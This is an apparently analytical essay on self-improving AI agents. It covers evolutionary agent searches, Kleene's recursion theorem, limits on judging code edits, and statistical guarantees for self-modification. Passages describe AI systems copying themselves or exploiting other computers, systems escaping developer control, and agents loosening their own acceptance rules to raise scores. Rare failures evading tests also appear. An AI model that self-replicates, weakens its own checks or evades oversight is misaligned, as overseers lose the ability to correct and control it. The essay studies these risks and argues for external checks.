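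After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 competition problems that the search had not used. The starting agent solved 12.7%, and the best agent from a search with a fixed problem set solved 32.0%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the two searches to the fixed set, which no longer led agents to learn new things once they had mastered part of it.

The comparison supports this only weakly, partly because there was only one run of each kind. Li and colleagues also tested nine agents from the run with changing problems on the 244 problems, but only two from the fixed run, so the first run had more chances to produce a high score. One of its agents had already reached 38.9% in generation 2, when c had risen only to 1.11. About half of its final lead over the fixed run therefore appeared before the problems had become much harder.

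The adjusted scores were not a reliable guide either. Multiplying the reported solve rates by the coefficients for each generation gives:

| Agent | Solved in the search | c | Adjusted score | Solved of the 244 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 36.8% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 12.7% |
| Generation 2 | 61.8% | 1.11 | 0.69 | 38.9% |
| Generation 9 | 32.9% | 2.07 | 0.68 | 11.9% |
| Generation 15 | 30.3% | 3.17 | 0.96 | 45.1% |

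The agents from generations 2 and 9 have almost the same adjusted score, but the later one did worse than the starting agent on the separate problems. This may be partly because the two sets contain different kinds of problems. Selection on noisy scores may also contribute. The system measures the new difficulty with the agent that has just scored highest. That agent has probably been lucky, so its score will tend to fall on a second attempt even if the problems stay the same. The system counts that fall as added difficulty, and the errors compound over generations.

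Even with a reliable checker, the search may not reward every useful step. Most successful agents wrote a whole proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again. Some learned to split a theorem into smaller lemmas and check each one, as the best hand-designed systems do. These agents usually failed to combine the lemmas into a complete proof and got no credit for the lemmas alone, although proving them might have been a stepping stone to a much better design.

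### Selection by developers and selection by competition

In all these systems, people choose what the test rewards, and an outer program selects which agents reproduce. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry call this a "breeder" setting in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (PNAS, April 2026). They also discuss what happens in an "ecosystem" setting, where nobody makes those choices. Rana and Singh (2026) consider the distinction especially useful in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*.

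A breeder chooses which animals have offspring, but in an ecosystem, organisms that survive and reproduce become more common whether or not anybody wants more of them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, applies the usual conditions for natural selection to AI: systems differ, new versions inherit features from earlier ones, and some features make a system more likely to spread. Being accurate or cheap can help a system spread, but so can being good at self-preservation.

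The DGM and its successors are breeder systems, so their developers can correct a benchmark that rewards the wrong thing and start again. An ecosystem has no benchmark to correct, and a system that performs badly for its users can still spread if it is good at getting copied. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, breeder-like control makes catastrophic outcomes less likely, but a system could escape from it.

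Maarten Boudry replied to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in PNAS that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but that they overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that breeding can go wrong too, because developers increasingly have to judge complex systems by their "phenotypic" behaviour, meaning what the systems do in tests. Such tests can miss rare failures. An agent that fails disastrously in one of every 1,000 tasks has a 94% chance (0.999⁶⁰) of getting through 60 tasks without such a failure.

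They also point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that this ability did not come from evolution, but argue that it makes a move from the breeder to the ecosystem setting possible. Their argument does not establish how likely that move is or how anyone would recognise it. Rana and Singh therefore ask for measurable thresholds that regulators could use to decide when a system has become capable enough of evolving to need special controls.

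## Kleene's recursion theorem and the undecidability of improvement

No evaluator that reads the code of an agent and an edited copy, instead of testing them on a sample of tasks, can always determine correctly whether the edit is an improvement. A short proof uses the recursion theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938, which also explains how a program can work with its own full description.

### How a program can use its own text

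A program's source code is text, so other programs can read it as input. Let run(p, x) be the output of program p on input x. Two runs count as equal if they give the same output or if both go on forever. In one common form, Kleene's second recursion theorem concerns a procedure f that always finishes and turns any program into a program:

For every such f, there is a program e with run(e, x) = run(f(e), x) for all x.

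The proof constructs e in three steps:

1. For any program u, let d(u) be a program that first runs u on u's own text and then runs the result, as a program, on x. So run(d(u), x) = run(run(u, u), x). Writing d(u) only means pasting u into a template, which always finishes, even if running u on itself doesn't.
2. Let v be a program that computes f(d(u)) for any input u.
3. Let e = d(v). Then run(e, x) = run(run(v, v), x) = run(f(d(v)), x) = run(f(e), x).

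To get a program that uses its own description, take any computation Q with two inputs, a program p and an ordinary input x. Let f(p) be the program "compute Q(p, x)", with the text of p already filled in. The theorem then gives a program e with

run(e, x) = Q(e, x).

A programmer can therefore always include the instruction "obtain my own source code". If Q counts the characters in p, e prints its own length. If Q returns p, e prints its own source code. If Q simulates p for up to T steps, e simulates itself. Nigel Cutland, who wrote a textbook on computability, called this introspection. But recording a step takes at least one step, so a program that records its own run step by step can never reach the end of that run.

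The theorem also implies that no fixed editing procedure can improve the behaviour of every program, because for any such procedure f, there is a program whose behaviour f doesn't change. This may not matter much in practice. For instance, if f makes every program add 1 to its output, the only programs whose behaviour stays the same are those that never produce an output.

### Von Neumann's threshold

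Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton is another case of the theorem. If f(p) is a program that builds the machine p describes, then e builds itself. Von Neumann also wanted to explain how living organisms have evolved into more complex ones, when machines usually make things simpler than themselves. In a passage that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang quote, he described a "minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative". An automaton below this size can only make simpler automata, while one above it can make others that are as complex as itself or more so.

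His design makes this possible because the constructor builds whatever the blueprint describes. An altered blueprint therefore produces an altered machine, which also inherits the altered blueprint. If the change damages the constructor, copier or controller, the machine usually can't reproduce. But if it affects an additional part that does other work, all later offspring inherit the change, and selection can favour useful ones.

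Von Neumann never defined complication exactly, but he described it as "the potentiality to do things". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest that the length of a machine's shortest description could serve as a modern measure. By that measure, a program without outside input can hardly produce anything more complex than itself. Its millionth descendant can be described by the original program, the number 1,000,000 (about 20 bits), and the instruction to run the process that many times. Any further information has to come from outside, for example from random mutations or test results. But this measure leaves out much of what von Neumann meant, since a chess program can become much stronger by playing against itself.

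### Why no procedure recognises every improvement

Suppose an agent receives an endless series of tasks and earns 1 unit of reward for each. A better policy would earn 2. Now take any program P that needs no input, and modify the agent as follows:

```
def answer(task):
    if not P.finished:
        P.run_one_step()
    if P.finished:
        return better_policy(task)
    return old_policy(task)
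```

If P eventually stops, the agent earns 2 units per task from then on. If P runs forever, the agent keeps giving the same answers as before. The modification is therefore an improvement if and only if P stops.

P could be a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so knowing whether this modification helps would mean knowing whether the conjecture is true.

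A procedure that correctly judged every modification could be used to determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, and Kleene's theorem gives a short proof. Suppose a procedure H always determines correctly whether a program stops. By the theorem, there is a program that obtains its own text, runs H on it, and then runs forever if H's output is "stops" and stops if the output is "runs forever". H is wrong about this program, so no such H exists.

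This rules out a judge that always answers and is always right, but not one that is right about nearly all the edits people care about, or one that sometimes gives no answer. A Gödel machine with true axioms is a judge of the last kind, because it accepts an edit only after finding a proof and otherwise keeps searching. A benchmark always gives an answer, so it must be wrong about some edits.

Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute. If some programs have the property and others don't, no procedure can always tell from a program's text whether it has the property. The proof is almost the same. Let a be a program with the property and b a program without it. If such a procedure existed, Kleene's theorem would give a program that runs the procedure on its own text, then behaves like b if the answer is yes and like a if the answer is no, so the answer would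 be wrong either way.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang apply Rice's theorem to the property of reaching a certain utility. They assume that utility depends only on what a program outputs for each input, so their argument doesn't cover edits that make an agent faster without changing its answers.

### What a finite lifetime changes

Schmidhuber disputes the claim that Rice's theorem limits a Gödel machine to proving trivial improvements. He says many computer science theorems are trivial in the unusual sense used here, but not to scientists. He adds that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a typical Gödel machine handles a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

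He is right that a time limit removes the undecidability. If an agent runs for at most T steps and can receive only finitely many inputs, one could in principle simulate every possible run of the old and new versions and compare the results. In the example with P, this would show whether P stops in time to help.

But such simulations have no general shortcut. Suppose a judge could always predict, in far fewer than T steps, what any program will answer within T steps. A program could then obtain its own text, run the judge on itself, and give a different answer from the one predicted, all within T steps. So in the worst case, judging a program takes roughly as long as running it.

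The number of possible input histories is a greater problem. An agent that receives just 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰, and checking a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. A proof can sometimes cover them all, as in the example of the faster sorting routine, but the argument about the judge shows that easy proofs can't exist for every edit. Without a proof, one has to check a sample.

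An agent may also keep running after its evaluation ends. An evaluator that observes an agent for a million steps can't distinguish a useful edit from an otherwise identical one that deletes the agent's files at step 1,000,001. To rule this out, the evaluation would have to cover the agent's entire run and those of any successors it creates.

### Introspective self-improvement programs

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang combine Kleene's theorem with an evaluation of limited length. Their introspective self-improvement program works in a loop:

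1. It recovers its own source code.
2. A simulator runs that code for at most T steps and records what happens.
3. An evaluator V turns the record into a verdict, such as a score.
4. A modifier M uses the verdict and the old code to write a new program, which runs next.

The paper first defines this program by an equation of the form run(e, x) = run(f(e), x), where f is the whole process of simulation, evaluation and modification. Taken literally, this means the program behaves the same before and after the modification, so if utility depends only on behaviour, nothing has improved. The paper's appendix uses a better definition, in which the program outputs its modified code. Such a program exists because Q(p, x) can be defined as the modified version of p.

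#### The completeness and necessity claims

The paper's completeness theorem states that any such program can reach every possible source code through a finite series of self-modifications, including changes to the code that performs the modifications. To change that code, the program stores the new version as inactive data, transfers control to it, and then overwrites the old version.

As stated, the theorem is false. By the paper's definition, each program has exactly one successor, produced by its own V and M, so a program whose modifier always returns the code unchanged will never become anything else. The proof substitutes other modifiers, including one that just outputs the desired code. This shows that the design can accommodate any change, which is a much weaker claim than that each program can make every change.

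Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that no safety rule inside a program is permanently secure, because some series of modifications would remove it. But a program may have a modifier that never changes the rule. The theorem therefore shows only that the design doesn't protect internal rules, not that every such rule is at risk. This is still a good reason to keep important checks outside the code that an agent can edit, as the developers of the Lean proof agents did.

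The necessity theorem concerns programs that can make any chosen change to any part of themselves. It makes two assumptions:

- The program is self-contained, so nothing outside it supplies its source code.
- The program works out each change itself. Random damage and edits by someone else don't count.

A program that can make any change to its own code can also make an empty change, which requires it to output its complete source code. A finite text can't contain a full copy of itself as one of its parts, so the program must generate its text some other way. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that it must consist of a body, a stored description of that body, and an interpreter that expands the description. Their argument shows that the program must be able to generate its own text, but not quite that it must have this layout.

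#### The claimed equivalence with the Gödel machine

The paper also claims that adapted introspective programs are equivalent to Gödel machines. The adaptation replaces V with a proof checker and M with a search for proofs, and adds the Gödel machine's axioms and utility function. Two programs are equivalent here if they start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order, and respond identically to the environment between rewrites. If the axioms are consistent and a formula can express the utility, Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem then also applies to the adapted program.

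At most, this would show that a Gödel machine can take the form of an introspective program. The optimality comes from the proof requirement, so it does not extend to a program that uses a benchmark as its evaluator. The adapted program also inherits the Gödel machine's difficulty approving successors, which follows from Löb's theorem.

The proof has gaps too. When the search finds no proof in a given round, the modifier is supposed to return the code unchanged and also to save the search's progress in that code. It can't do both, and the paper defines any change to the code as a rewrite. The equivalence also ignores the time the simulation takes, although a Gödel machine's utility can depend on every step.

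### Is there an introspection threshold?

The paper's main idea is an analogy with von Neumann's threshold, which none of these theorems establishes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that AI systems need a certain capacity to simulate and understand themselves before they can keep improving without human help. Below this introspection threshold, errors would accumulate and progress would stall.

They point out that language models often stop improving after a few rounds of revising their own answers, and can get worse without outside feedback. They also mention model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose diversity over generations. But they acknowledge that model collapse would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself, so it isn't evidence for the threshold. They also acknowledge that no one has a numerical measure of the relevant capacity, and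 that crossing the threshold would not guarantee better performance.

A complete self-description is not sufficient for improvement, since a self-printing program has one and never improves. It is also not necessary for every kind of improvement, because the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine got better at programming without access to their model's weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang would reply that their conjecture concerns improvement without external help, and those agents still depended on an external benchmark. That restriction makes the conjecture harder to test, because it excludes most of the systems that have improved so far.

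#### Agents that can read only their scaffold

Whether a coding agent meets the formal conditions depends on what counts as part of the agent. If the foundation model counts, the agent's source files don't describe it completely, and it can't make arbitrary changes to itself because the model's weights are frozen. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang take this view of Gödel Agent and call its self-modification partial.

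If the agent is only the scaffold, it can read and change all of its own text. But the operating system supplies that text, so the agent is not self-contained in the sense of the theorem. The edits also come from the model, which is now outside the agent. A coding agent therefore fails the theorem's conditions whether or not it includes the model. This matters little in practice, since the agent can open its own files.

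Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also argue that a language model could describe its own weights only approximately, because weights are numerical and errors would build up from one generation to the next. This is unconvincing for models on digital computers, which store weights as a finite number of bits that a program can copy exactly. The weights far exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, but a program can process them in pieces. The more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to work out from billions of numbers which changes would improve the model.

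### What language models know about themselves

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review studies of whether language models have "privileged access" to their own workings, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer could not get as easily. They report conflicting results. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour in new situations better than a second model trained to predict the first. This suggests that the first model used information that its observable behaviour didn't reveal.

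Song and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in a study of 21 models. They compared the models' explicit judgements about language with the probabilities the models assigned to the same sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to other models. In another experiment, models could estimate their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are, but they estimated another model's temperature equally well.

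Other studies in the review found that models have partial access to their own internal processing. Li and colleagues (2025) reported that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity. Lindsey (2026) found that models such as Claude 4 have some awareness of concepts in their own processing, but that this awareness depends heavily on the prompt and the network layer. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to have certain tendencies, such as a taste for risk, and the models could describe those tendencies accurately. Even good self-descriptions don't always help, though. Lu and colleagues (2025) observed that reasoning models sometimes reinforce their mistakes when they reflect on their answers.

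Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call this mixture "quasi-introspection". Their conclusion that current models haven't shown complete introspection is reasonable, but most of these studies test whether a model can predict or describe its own behaviour, whereas the theorems are about programs that can reproduce their own source code. A program can have its complete source code and still be unable to predict whether it will ever stop, and a model might predict its answers very well without knowing any of its weights.

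Better self-prediction could still help an agent that edits only its scaffold. The agent might predict that a new tool will cause its model to make mistakes, and skip the test. But the studies don't measure how well models predict the effects of such edits.

### When self-modification preserves learning guarantees

Test scores can remain reliable under certain conditions while a system modifies itself, even if no one can judge every edit. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) derives such conditions from classical learning theory. Its learner uses examples to choose a predictor from a family, and self-modification can change that family.

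The capacity of a family of predictors is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible yes-or-no way. For example, a polynomial of degree d can classify points on a line by labeling them "yes" where it is positive and "no" where it is negative. This family has capacity d + 1. A polynomial of degree 19 can therefore match any labels on 20 examples, even random ones, so a perfect score on those examples is no evidence that it will classify new ones correctly.

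Suppose an agent raises the degree whenever this improves its score. Each change looks helpful, but without a limit on the degree, the agent can eventually match any finite set of examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin's main theorem is about the family of all predictors that an agent could reach through its modifications. A learning guarantee that holds for every distribution of data is possible if and only if this family has finite capacity. The guarantee is that enough examples will, with high probability, lead to a predictor almost as good as the best in the family.

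Limiting each version separately is not enough. A program with one fixed table of answers forms a family with a single member, so its capacity is 0. But an agent that can replace the table with any other table can match any set of labels, so the combined family has infinite capacity. The family of programs available to a coding agent also has infinite capacity if the agent is allowed to write programs of any length.

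Limiting patch length makes the capacity finite, but it can still be far too large for current benchmarks. If patches can be up to 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters, a standard bound requires about 35,000 test tasks for 95% confidence that every patched agent's score is within 10 points of its true success rate. For 80 agents chosen without looking at the test tasks, the bound requires only about 400.

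These figures are for the worst case. Wang, Dorchen and Jin note that large neural networks often do much better on new data than such bounds suggest, so an agent outside the conditions may keep learning well, but without this kind of guarantee. Their theorem also assumes that all examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which is a poor description of a search that changes its own tests.

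They also propose a rule for accepting modifications, called Two-Gate:

- The error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.
- The new family must stay within a larger family of limited capacity, which the designer fixes before looking at the validation data.

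Suppose ε is 3 points and τ is 2, so the measured error must fall by 8 points. If it falls from 50% to 42%, the old true error was at least 47% and the new one is at most 45%, so the true error fell by at least 2 points. Because ε applies to the whole larger family at once, the agent can use the same validation data for many modifications. The rule can also accept only a limited number of changes, at most ten if the true error starts at 50% and the best possible predictor has an error of 30%.

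The validation requirement would be very strict for the systems described earlier. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, the average edit raised the score by about 1 point. It would also reject every stepping stone that scores worse than its parent. An archive-based search could work without this requirement and keep the limit on capacity. Its steps would no longer be guaranteed improvements, but the final agent's score would still be within ε of its true performance.

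*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same result to safety. It treats human feedback and other safety measures as signals an agent has to learn from. If the agent's capacity grows without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer carry over to new situations. The theorem supports the warning that corrections aren't guaranteed to carry over, but it doesn't show that they will fail for any particular agent.

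Two-Gate protects an agent only if the agent can't weaken the rule. An agent that can edit its acceptance rule might find that a looser rule raises its score. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or allowing only changes that provably keep the limit on capacity. The last option also requires protecting the check on those changes, a problem they do not claim to have solved.
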